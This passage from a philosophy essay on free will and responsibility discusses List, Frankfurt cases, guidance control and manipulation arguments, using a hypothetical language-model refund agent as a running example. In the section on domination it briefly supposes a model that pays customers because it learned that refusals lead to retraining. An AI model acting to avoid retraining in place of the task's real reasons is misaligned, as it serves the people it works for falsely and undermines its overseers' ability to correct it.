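Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin compare abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone drops the box, because the foam masks its fragility. Fara proposes that a person is able to do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries in suitable circumstances. A pianist who freezes at an audition still has the ability to play the sonata, but her nerves mask it. Since things in a deterministic world can have dispositions they never show, people in such a world can have abilities they never use. Vihvelin treats free will as a bundle of dispositions that includes forming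 intentions in response to reasons. Her account helps with the case of the man and the lift, because his terror interferes with his disposition to form intentions in this way.

The view fits the refund agent well. Tests might show that it refuses late customers who send a restaurant bill instead of a hospital letter. It keeps this disposition while paying someone who was ill. If the shop installed a filter that turned every refusal into a payment, the filter would mask the disposition without removing it.

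Drawing on Ann Whittle, List objects that a general ability is not enough. The pianist can play the sonata in general, but in the ordinary sense she couldn't have played it well at that audition. This is a good objection if we want to know whether to blame her, but it matters less for agency, because a system that acts for goals mainly needs a standing capacity to do different things for different reasons. The dispositional view explains how a determined system can have that capacity even when only one action will happen.

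### List's two levels

List accepts the stronger requirement that a free agent must be able to do otherwise in the sense that another action is possible for it. Determinism, he points out, says that the complete physical state of the world makes only one future physically possible. He denies that this leaves only one action possible for the agent.

A small model shows how this could be. Suppose there are four micro-states, each a complete physical description of the refund agent and its surroundings. Two of them, m1 and m2, can occur while the agent is considering the letter. The rules are deterministic, so m1 always leads to m3, in which the agent pays, and m2 always leads to m4, in which it refuses. The difference between m1 and m2 is a detail, such as the seed, that a description of the agent's beliefs and goals would leave out. In both, the agent has read the letter, believes the customer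 was ill, and aims to apply the policy fairly, so at this coarser level they are the same macro-state, M.

| Micro-state before | Macro-state before | Micro-state after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | M | m3 | Pays |
| m2 | M | m4 | Refuses |

Someone who knows that the system is in m1 can work out that it will pay. But M can lead to either action, so both are possible relative to M. List calls this agential possibility. Similarly, in physics, many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, so the temperature alone does not determine where each molecule will go.

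List also states the idea formally. Let a history h give the system's state at every time, and let h(t) be the part of the history up to time t. A system is deterministic if, for any two of its possible histories h and h′ and any time t,

h(t) = h′(t) implies h = h′

A system is deterministic if any two of its histories that agree up to some time also agree afterwards. The physical histories in the table meet this condition because they never agree. Let σ be the function that assigns each micro-state its macro-state, so that σ(m1) = σ(m2) = M. Applying σ to both histories gives two macro-level histories that agree at the start and then differ. The system is therefore deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agency, even though each micro-state determines its macro-state.

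The way people use the word "can" gives List some support. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of something". You can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of your bank balance. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise presumably means in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle since the universe began.

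### Ignorance, dice and luck

Critics say this indeterminism is only ignorance. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares List's model to a simple video game. As far as the player can tell, the game could go on to either of two scenes. But the same position on screen can come from two different states of the code, each of which leads to only one scene. A player who found out which state the code was in would conclude that she had never had a real alternative.

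In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that the objection only restates the system's lower-level determinism, which he has already granted. Whether a system is deterministic at the higher level depends only on its higher-level states. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, he says van Inwagen's argument makes a category mistake because it mixes statements about physics with statements about what agents can do.

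The charge of a category mistake is not convincing. *No Easy Compatibilism* gives the example of an electron in a particle collider. Someone who put it there by pressing a button may well have a choice about whether it is there, so it makes sense to ask what choices people have about physical facts. If nobody has a choice about the physical facts, and these settle what everyone does, then nobody seems to have a choice about what they do either. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar result with a probabilistic model. From assumptions that List's approach accepts, he derives that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level too.

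List's model shows that the two levels can differ, but not that we should ignore the micro-state when we ask what an agent can do. He needs a further reason for choosing the coarser level. Ignoring the micro-state means not holding the past fixed in full detail, and critics are right that this brings List close to the older compatibilists.

Having several possible outcomes under a coarse description can't be enough for freedom, because dice have them too. "The die is about to leave her hand" describes countless physical states, some of which lead to a four and others to a six. List recognizes that his model allows for ordinary chance as well as choice. He answers that we must need that level of description to explain what happens, and that the explanations must treat the possible outcomes as options. We explain a series of throws by giving each face a probability of one sixth, not by attributing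 desires to the die.

According to List, we can't do without this sort of explanation for people. Suppose he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. A physical account of the two journeys would be enormously complicated and would probably not reveal what they had in common, which is that each driver understood where he wanted to go and decided to take him there. Theories of decision also attribute a set of options to each person. Adding an option sometimes changes what a theory predicts even though the person doesn't choose it, which would be hard to understand if the person could not have chosen it.

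However, the explanations could turn out to work without real alternatives, since a driver may only need to believe that she has several options. List replies that decision theorists already distinguish the options a person notices from those she actually has. They do talk this way, but their theories would probably predict just as well if the unchosen options were possible only as far as anyone knew. List also concedes that a successful deterministic psychology would refute his account. If an agent's beliefs, desires and other psychological states allowed only one action, she would have no alternatives at the psychological level, which is where his account needs them.

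He also has to explain why the action isn't a fluke if the agent's psychological state allows several. List's example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church. According to List, Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by betraying his convictions. Both actions were possible and he endorsed only one. (Harry Frankfurt drew a more radical lesson and denied that responsibility requires alternatives at all.)

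### When someone picks the micro-state

Nobody chose between m1 and m2 in the small model, but an engineer could make the equivalent choice for the refund agent by picking its seed. In the earlier one-word example, with scores of 2 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", the agent pays in 88% of runs at a temperature of 1. If the engineer wants a refusal, she can try seeds in private until one produces it, which takes about eight attempts on average, and then use that seed when the customer writes.

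List's account seems to imply that the agent could still have paid, because it was in M and M allows both actions. Even so, the engineer made sure that it would refuse. Agential possibility concerns which actions the agent's beliefs and goals leave open, not who or what selects one of them. An arbitrary number usually determines the selection, but here the engineer did. An agent can therefore have alternatives in List's sense while someone else decides which of them it takes.

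The engineer's power is limited if she can change only the seed. If the score for "pay" were 10 instead of 2, she would need about 22,000 attempts on average to find a refusal. At a temperature close to zero, she would never find one. She has the most influence when the agent scores the options nearly equally, and hardly any when it strongly favours one. A controller who could set every part of the micro-state, including the activity inside the network, would not face this limit.

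### A chess computer, a Minecraft player and a drone

List's three conditions for free will are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. In his view, a system has causal control if its goals and representations explain its actions better than its low-level states do. He borrows the idea of a control variable, something that systematically changes an outcome when we change it. If List intends to vote yes in a committee, his arm goes up, and without the intention it stays down. The exact state of each neuron is a poor control variable, because slightly different neural states would also have raised his arm.

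The refund agent plausibly passes this test. Someone who wants it to refuse more claims will do better by telling it that the shop has tightened its policy than by adjusting a few of its many weights at random.

List denies that a chess computer has free will, as he does for the thermostat, because we can describe it just as well as a machine with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The computer does consider the legal moves and play the one it rates highest, so at first it also seems to meet his conditions. But he would attribute free will only where treating the system as a choice-maker is "explanatorily clearly superior".

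This verdict is less secure for a chess computer than for a thermostat. There are far too many chess positions to write the rule out case by case, so in practice we would have to state it as "play the move that the program rates highest", and List admits in a footnote that this may reintroduce choice. A language model can be redescribed in a similar way, since its software maps each text and seed to the next token. It differs from the chess computer mostly in how hard that description would be to use. List accepts that free will may come in degrees, so a blurred boundary is compatible with his view, but his test doesn't give a sharp answer for any particular machine.

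List leaves open whether any current AI system meets his conditions. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some do. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a computer game about exploring, gathering materials and building. It proposes tasks for itself, writes short programs to carry them out, and revises them when they fail. The other is Spitenik, an imagined killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

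Martela concluded that both have goals, face real alternatives and control what they do through their intentions, which he calls functional free will. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that, in his view, an agent can have alternatives through internal processes such as deliberation and foresight, without escaping causality. The Debrief quotes him as saying that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict the latest agents. He doesn't attribute physical free will to them, which Ethical Psychology (2025) describes as the ability to alter physical chains of causes. List broadly agrees with the approach but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will because it might suggest that the functional kind is lesser.

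Voyager is a good example of a system we understand better by asking what it is trying to do. If it digs for iron, the natural explanation is that it wants an iron pickaxe and has no iron. Spitenik is a less useful example, because Martela imagined it and could give it whatever abilities the argument needed. Even for Voyager, the explanation uses a goal, some options and a plan, and it is a further question whether having these amounts to free will.

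*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology, accepts List's conditions as necessary for free will but argues that they are not sufficient, because they describe only functional autonomy. A system with functional autonomy pursues its goals flexibly without a human operator but cannot revise those goals. Strong free will, the next level, requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. The two philosophers think this takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. They place all current AI systems at the lowest level, functional autonomy.

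The critics worry that developers will escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. List's account doesn't support that excuse, because it holds that responsibility requires more than free will, and it allows developers to be responsible as well. List also argues at length that goals and beliefs are real and are often the causes that make the difference, so the critics misread him when they say he treats descriptions of them as convenient summaries with no causal power. Their strongest point is about where goals come from. The refund agent can decide how to apply the shop's policy but probably can't decide to stop caring about refunds. This may well be a reason to deny it free will in a demanding sense, but not to deny that it acts, since the critics themselves describe systems at the lowest level as pursuing ends.

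### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) makes a more direct attack in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which concerns the random draw that a language model's software uses to pick each token. He argues that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks a model's words are like a thermometer's reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

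Keshet argues that sampling a language model's output does not involve the system weighing alternatives and committing itself to one. Software can draw from all the tokens, from only the few most probable, or from the smallest group whose combined probability passes some threshold. Each method can produce different answers to the same prompt, but Keshet considers them all statistical selection. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, even when a model produces several solutions and picks the most frequent.

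Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. List agrees, and distinguishes the indeterminism of a random generator from the indeterminism of having several options. But the point about sampling adds little to Keshet's case against language models. If their words mean nothing to them, this is equally true when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, set the temperature to zero to remove randomness and still credited a language model with a compatibilist form of free will, because it adjusted its judgments about moral dilemmas in response to new information.

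In reply to compatibilists, Keshet accepts that free will could consist in responding to reasons, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. This contrast is doubtful, because a statistical mechanism can also respond to reasons, if different reasons would lead it to a different action. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn only to predict the next token in existing text, without sampling, but reinforcement learning uses answers the model has generated.

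We can measure randomness and responsiveness to reasons separately. To measure randomness, an engineer keeps the letter the same and changes the seed. To measure responsiveness, she changes the letter and compares the rates of payment. Suppose that a hospital letter gives "pay" a score 2 higher than "refuse", while a restaurant bill gives it a score 2 lower. The formula for temperature then yields these figures:

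| Temperature | Pays after hospital letter | Pays after restaurant bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

As the temperature falls, the agent becomes more predictable and its decisions depend more on what the customer sent. If its freedom lay in the randomness, it would be freest at high temperatures, where the customer's letter matters least. At a temperature of 1, it refuses 12% of the customers who send hospital letters even though paying them scores higher, and these refusals look more like slips than decisions.

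Chance plays a somewhat different role if the agent writes out its reasoning before it decides. A random draw early on might lead it to mention the risk of fraud. It might then notice that the dates in the letter don't match and refuse for that reason. Chance affected which considerations came up, but the refusal still depended on the dates. Similarly, a clerk who happened to read about a forged letter at breakfast may check the next one more carefully, and if she finds a mistake and turns the claim down, she has still made a decision.

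## A controller who stands by and never acts: Frankfurt cases

Before 1969, compatibilists and incompatibilists usually agreed that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. They disagreed about whether determinism takes that ability away. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected the shared assumption, which he named the principle of alternate possibilities. If he was right, compatibilists don't need to find alternatives in a deterministic world. The argument against the refund agent also couldn't use a lack of alternatives to show a lack of agency, because anyone who can be responsible for an action without alternatives can perform it without them.

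### Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we would excuse him. But if he would have given in to the threat and yet acts only for his original reasons, we would judge him as if nobody had threatened him. The threat was strong enough to secure the action in both cases, so our judgments must differ because of why he acted.

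A critic could say that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against his wishes, he will make Jones decide the other way, using a drug, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Otherwise he will do nothing. As it turns out, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

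The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) quotes a well-known Frankfurt case by John Martin Fischer. Black, a surgeon, removes a tumour from Jones's brain and leaves a device behind. The device will make Jones choose the Republican if he shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, but Jones votes for the Republican unprompted.

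He could not have voted for the Democrat, yet it seems wrong to excuse him on that ground. His lack of an alternative "played no role at all in leading him to act", as Frankfurt puts it, and without Black everything would have happened the same way. In ordinary cases of compulsion, whatever makes an action unavoidable also produces it, as a kleptomaniac's craving does. Frankfurt thinks the principle looks obvious because we have such cases in mind and don't notice that something can make an action unavoidable without producing it.

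Frankfurt proposed instead that a person is not responsible for an action if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise. Under this rule, someone who had to do something but also really wanted to do it may still be responsible. Frankfurt saw no conflict between the rule and responsibility in a deterministic world.

Black's plan depends on prediction. To prevent a decision, he has to act before Jones makes it, but if he steps in unnecessarily, Jones no longer decides for himself. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. Black could rely on the twitch even if nothing in the distant past determined it. Frankfurt also allows a machine or even natural forces to take Black's place.

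### Flickers of freedom

Perhaps Jones did have an alternative. He could not have avoided voting for the Republican, but he could have avoided doing so *on his own*, because Black might have had to make him. Margery Naylor defended a reply of this kind in 1984. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are robust enough to matter. If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been a puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for voting as he did on his own.

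Maria Alvarez makes the reply more precise. She argues that if Black had taken over, the movements of Jones's body would not have been an action, so Jones could have failed to perform the action he performed. That may well be true, but people who think responsibility requires alternatives usually have in mind a choice between, say, keeping a promise and breaking it, and Jones has no such choice.

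David Widerker uses this against Frankfurt. If we blame Jones for his vote, Jones can ask what he should have done instead, and being taken over by Black is a poor answer. Widerker thinks blame is unreasonable when there is no good answer. Frankfurt's defenders can reply that we blame Jones for what he decided and for his reasons, both of which would have been the same without Black. Widerker raises a serious question about blame, but it gives us no reason to doubt that Jones voted.

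A few philosophers hold that action itself requires alternatives. They point out that stumbling and blushing are unavoidable, and that these happen to us rather than being things we do. This would support the claim that a system with no other course open to it is not an agent. But an addict who can't resist a drug still seems to take it, and if determinism is true, the view implies that nobody has ever done anything. It also seems to imply that a device that never switched on turned Jones's deliberate vote into a mere event. Helen Steward, who holds a view of this kind, can answer that Jones could at least have refrained from that particular act of deciding, in which case action requires only a very slight alternative.

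### The dilemma about the twitch

Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet separately developed a more influential objection, which concerns the twitch that Black relies on as a sign. Either the twitch guarantees that Jones will vote for the Republican, or it doesn't.

If the twitch guarantees the vote, something earlier determines what Jones does. Incompatibilists deny that people are responsible for what they are determined to do, so they will say that Jones isn't responsible, whether or not Black is there. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the vote, Jones can twitch, so that Black doesn't intervene, and then vote for the Democrat. That is an ordinary alternative, much more than a flicker of freedom. So in either case, Jones is not both clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

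Fischer grants for the sake of argument that the twitch guarantees the vote and that Jones may therefore not be responsible. He argues that Black still can't be the reason, because Black had no effect on Jones. So if determinism excuses Jones, it can't be merely because it leaves him without alternatives.

Derk Pereboom tries to construct a case that doesn't depend on a guarantee. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He will decide against it only if a strong moral reason comes to mind, and even then he might go ahead. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him cheat if one does. No such reason occurs to him, and Joe cheats without the device acting. The device could have acted in time because it responds to something Joe would need before he could decide not to cheat. He could have thought of a moral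 reason, but that would only have set off the device.

In 1998, Alfred Mele and David Robb described a case without the sign. Bob is deliberating about whether to steal a car, and nothing determines how his deliberation will end. Black has already started a second process in Bob's brain. At a set moment, this process will make Bob decide to steal the car unless he decides to steal it on his own at that same moment, which he does. Black started the process without knowing what Bob would do, so he needed no forecast.

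Critics ask what stops the second process from also causing the decision if it is still running at the last moment. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's own deliberation takes priority when the two coincide. They add that the process disables the parts of Bob's brain that he would need for a contrary decision, which raises the question of whether his decision is still undetermined. Pereboom compares Bob's situation to that of an atom that could otherwise swerve at random at any point, but is falling down a tube that fits it exactly. Even though the tube never has to push the atom back, it is no longer obvious that the atom's path is undetermined.

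None of these stories has settled the dispute, which is mostly about whether an *undetermined* person can lack alternatives. But the refund agent with a fixed seed is determined, so an incompatibilist will deny that it is responsible whether or not there is a controller. The dilemma gives her no further argument that it fails to act.

### Can Jones do otherwise if Black stays idle?

Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks everyone so far has conceded far too much by assuming that Black leaves Jones with at most a flicker of freedom. She distinguishes two kinds of controller. One reacts when Jones *begins* to make a choice the controller doesn't want, so Jones is still free to begin it. Similarly, John Locke's man who happily stays in a room, unaware that the door is locked, could still have tried to leave. The other kind, like Frankfurt's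 Black, reacts to an earlier sign and seems to leave Jones no alternative.

Vihvelin argues that even this Black does not take away Jones's ability to do otherwise if he stays idle. She imagines that she always bets on heads and has a friend, also called Black, who can foretell any coin toss. Every morning he predicts that evening's toss. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin to land heads. If he foresees heads, he does nothing and may be asleep by the time of the toss. One evening, after he has done nothing, a fair coin lands heads. Vihvelin says that she won fairly, because the chance of tails was one in two. Her opponent will never win while Black's powers last, but he could have won on about half of the evenings. She holds that Jones, likewise, could have voted for the Democrat as long as Black left him alone.

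The coin shows that an unused power doesn't alter the thing it could have been used on, but this may not settle what Jones was able to do. Cohen (2016), in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, objects that a controller on standby can also give someone an ability. For example, a woman might be too weak to lift a crate but have a device that will strengthen her arm if she is about to try. She can apparently lift the crate even when she doesn't try and the device stays off. If a device can give her an ability without being used, a controller who never acts can presumably take one away.

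In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman examines a more general way of defending the principle. It relies on Kratzer's point that "can" always means "can, in view of something". Jones could not have voted for the Democrat in view of Black's presence, but he could have in view of his own state of mind alone. A defender of the principle may say that responsibility requires alternatives in the second sense.

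Kaiserman argues that this doesn't work. Suppose Ann's kleptomania makes her steal a bag. We excuse her, supposedly because she could not have done otherwise. Now suppose Ann steals the bag for reasons of her own while her kleptomania lies dormant, though it would have forced her to steal if she had decided against it. This time she seems responsible. The defender needs a sense of "could" in which Ann could have refrained when the illness was dormant but not when it was active. But the illness would have defeated any decision to refrain in both cases, which differ only in whether it caused the theft.

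We can define "could" so that it tracks this difference. Kaiserman compares the result to a theory that every bachelor can walk on Mars, in a special sense of "can" that depends on whether someone is an unmarried man. The theory would be true, but we would learn nothing about bachelors from it. Similarly, the cause of the theft already explains why we excuse Ann in one version and blame her in the other, so it isn't clear what talk of alternatives adds. Vihvelin's position seems open to the same objection, because on her view Jones's abilities depend on whether Black actually intervened.

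Kaiserman also has an objection to List, who holds a person's psychological state fixed. Even when Ann's kleptomania is active, her state of mind doesn't make the theft inevitable, since someone might arrive with a drug that cures her before she reaches for the bag. So Ann could have done otherwise in List's sense, and the principle fails to excuse her. List could also hold fixed the absence of the drug, but then he would need a reason for not holding Black fixed. (His own answer to Frankfurt is a version of the flicker reply.)

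### Control without alternatives

If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, it must require some other kind of control. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (1999) distinguishes regulative control, which involves real alternatives, from guidance control, with which an agent "can control his or her behavior without having control over it". He thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. A learner in a car with dual controls has guidance control when she steers right, even if her instructor would have turned the car right had she not done so.

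In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book from 1998, Fischer and Mark Ravizza start from the idea that a person guides an action if it comes from her own mechanism and the mechanism responds at least weakly to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. They go on to require *moderate* responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two parts:

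- **Receptivity** is the capacity to recognise reasons. The mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means that there are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, and that these situations form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons she can recognise must be moral.
- **Reactivity** is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into action. It need only be weak, which means that in at least one possible situation the agent recognises sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

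Both tests change the reasons and keep the kind of mechanism the same. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. To test for receptivity, we ask whether she would have recognised a price of $5 million as sufficient reason not to buy. Suppose she would, but sees nothing wrong with paying $6 million. Unless she can explain the difference, her pattern of reasons makes no sense and she fails the test. An ordinary buyer passes this part because she regards every price above some limit as too high. She must also recognise some moral reasons, such as the fact that the money in her purse belongs to a friend.

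Reactivity requires only one situation in which she sees the reason and keeps her money. She might be weak-willed enough to pay $400 when she knows she can't afford it, but she still counts as weakly reactive if she would hold back at $5 million. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by claiming that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to all of them, which many critics deny.

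Jones can pass the test with Black in the background. If we hold his ordinary deliberation fixed and give him a much better reason to vote for the Democrat, he recognises it and votes accordingly. In practice Black would prevent this, but then Black's device would produce the vote, and the device is a different mechanism from Jones's ordinary deliberation.

Todd and Tognazzini think the test counts some people as responsible who aren't. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't see yours that way. If the reasons he recognises still form an understandable pattern despite this gap, he counts as responsible for slapping you, although he could not recognise the reason against it. If they don't, he isn't responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, either, although he knows why he shouldn't. Todd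 and Tognazzini suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present, which seems sensible.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see themselves, based on evidence, as the agents of the behaviour it produces and as fair targets of praise and blame for it. Frankfurt looked for something similar in a person's desires about her own desires. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) challenges the whole account with a case in which an agent meets both conditions but, it argues, still doesn't guide what she does.

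### The maker who could step in

The maker of the refund agent can play Black's part. Suppose the maker wants late customers with hospital letters to get their money, and would retrain or override the agent if it were about to refuse one. In one run, the agent reads the letter, compares it with the policy and pays, and the maker does nothing. In another, the agent is about to refuse because the dates in the letter don't match, and the maker makes it pay the customer the same amount.

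Black's forecasting is easier to imagine here than with a human brain, because a maker who knows the seed can in principle run the agent beforehand.

| View | Untouched run | Overridden run |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom requires alternatives, given the maker's power | The agent is not free, because it would have paid anyway | The agent is not free, for the same reason |
| Flicker reply | The agent has a slight alternative if it might have needed forcing | The payment is not the agent's own action |
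| Vihvelin | The maker's unused power removes no ability | The maker's intervention removes the ability to refuse |
| Guidance control | The agent's usual process produces the payment and may pass the test | A different process produces the payment |

The view in the top row treats the two runs alike, so it is a poor guide to whether the agent acts. The agent pays because of what the letter says in the untouched run, whereas in the overridden run the customer gets her money because the maker wanted her to have it. Real interventions vary, and some leave more of the agent's own processing in place than this one does.

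We can apply the test for guidance control to the untouched run by keeping the model and software the same and changing the letter. The agent might pay after a two-week hospital stay and after a three-week one, but refuse if the customer sends a restaurant bill or a letter with the wrong dates. This pattern is understandable, and illness and honesty are moral considerations. If the agent instead paid after two weeks in hospital but not after three, we would have reason to doubt that it was responding to illness. A single refusal *because* the dates don't match would be enough for weak reactivity.

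The refund agent may also have a blind spot like Tony's, perhaps for hospital letters with an unusual layout. If it refuses a customer who sends such a letter, it would be odd to say that it guided the refusal just because it reads other customers' letters correctly.

Ownership is harder to establish. The agent can write "I decided to pay", but it is doubtful that this sentence expresses a view of itself based on evidence, or that the agent regards itself as a fair target of blame. Ownership may not require a biological mind, though. List cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely and are morally responsible partly because they act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. If the refund agent fails the ownership condition, Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that it isn't responsible for the payment. The agent may still have acted, because they proposed ownership as a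 condition for responsibility, not for action.

Frankfurt's argument covers only the power the maker holds in reserve. Black's device had no part in producing Jones's vote, whereas the maker's training helped produce the payment. Incompatibilists make the same point about determinism. They argue that if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature produce everything we do, rather than standing by in case they are needed. A critic can therefore accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and still object to the training the maker did months ago.

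### Living under someone else's power

Vihvelin defends her view of Black by comparing him to a government that could have her summarily thrown in jail. She writes that she is free to do as she likes because the government hasn't used this power. The philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an old idea of freedom that Roman and early modern writers had explained by contrast with slavery. Pettit considers a slave unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life, because he does everything with his master's permission. On this view, freedom is non-domination, which means nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices.

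Pettit objects to power over other people only when it is unchecked. A government that can jail anyone without charge dominates its citizens even if it jails nobody. Another government may have just as many police and prisons without dominating anyone, if laws, courts and elections really control how it uses them.

Those who think only interference makes people unfree reply that a master's power matters because he might use it. If he is certain never to interfere, they see nothing to object to. Pettit answers that the slave still depends on his master's goodwill. This is a good answer, because few people would consider guaranteed kindness a reason to stay a slave.

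So unused power can make someone unfree. This doesn't contradict what Frankfurt says about Jones, because Frankfurt is asking what explains an action and Pettit is asking how two people stand toward each other. If the slave plants beans all afternoon because he likes beans, he is acting for a reason. His master could have stopped him, but if the slave were not an agent, there would be no action to stop and no one to dominate. The slave is still an agent, even though he has lost his independence, which is a political good.

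A master's power can also affect what a slave does, even if the master never uses it. Jones knows nothing about Black, but a slave knows about his master and may flatter him or try not to annoy him. The power then helps explain the slave's behaviour, as a threat does when someone obeys from fear. He is still acting, though for reasons he would rather not have. Similarly, a model that paid customers because it had learned that refusals lead to retraining would be acting for a reason, but that reason would not be the customers' illness.

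Pettit's ideal may not apply to the refund agent, because he was writing about people, who have interests and a claim to run their own lives. If the agent has neither, the maker's power over it takes away nothing it was entitled to. The ideal applies more clearly to the shop's owner. If her business depends on the agent, and the maker can retrain it overnight without restraint from any contract, law or competitor, she lives under the maker's power even if the maker never retrains it.

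## People whose values were implanted: the manipulation arguments

Black never interferes with Jones in Frankfurt's example, so the story doesn't show how we should judge a person who willingly acts on values that someone else has changed. Some philosophers use stories about such people to argue that freedom depends partly on how a person came by her values. Others use them to argue that if a manipulated person is unfree, so is everyone in a deterministic world.

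### Wanting to want

Many of these stories challenge a theory that Frankfurt published in 1971, two years after his paper on Jones. As Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, the theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go for a run. A second-order desire is about a first-order one. A woman on a sofa may wish that she felt like running, or that her desire to run, rather than her desire to rest, would move her to act. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" to mean wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

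Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts, whom Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* also describes. The unwilling addict doesn't want his craving to move him to act, but it does, so he doesn't have the will he wants. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions and follows his strongest desire. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, even though his craving would have made him take it anyway.

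None of this depends on where the desires came from. Philosophers call such a theory structural, because its conditions concern only how a person's attitudes fit together when she acts. A historical theory adds a condition on how she acquired them. (Guidance control is historical, since it requires that people have made their mechanisms their own.) Frankfurt accepted in 1971 that somebody else might be responsible for a person's having free will. He later wrote that a person's autonomy and freedom in choosing "do not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose (quoted in De Marco and Cyr, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*).

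### Beth and Chuck

The philosopher Alfred Mele tests this claim with a story about two people who shaped their own characters. Beth was self-centred and somewhat cruel at school, worked for years to change, and became exceptionally kind. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty about it. He set out to get rid of his guilt and succeeded.

While Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's. They leave her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over and finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, since she now believes that morality is a system made by and for weaklings. She wants to act on her desire to kill George, and she does.

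Beth has the will she wants, so by Frankfurt's theory she kills George freely. Many people find this hard to believe, though they would blame Chuck for a murder he committed while acting on the same values. Mele concludes that it matters how a person acquired their values. Chuck made himself ruthless, whereas the psychologists destroyed the character that Beth had made for herself.

Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start life with. If people can ever become free, they must be able to act freely from values they did not choose. Cyr finds a similar thought in Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Its narrator, Mark, has brain damage that leaves him unable to enjoy anything, until a doctor gives him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can adjust his tastes with an imaginary slider. He uses it to fall in love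 with a woman, Julia, then worries that he isn't really the one who chose her. He eventually decides that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, so 4,000 more people make little difference.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must choose all their values, but Beth's case is different from a child's because a child's first values don't replace any that she had worked for. We can therefore agree with Cyr that unchosen values are compatible with freedom and still think the psychologists took something from Beth.

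She still has agency in the ordinary sense after the manipulators change her, since she makes a plan to kill George and carries it out. If she had killed him in her sleep, the story would not challenge Frankfurt's view.

### Pereboom's four cases

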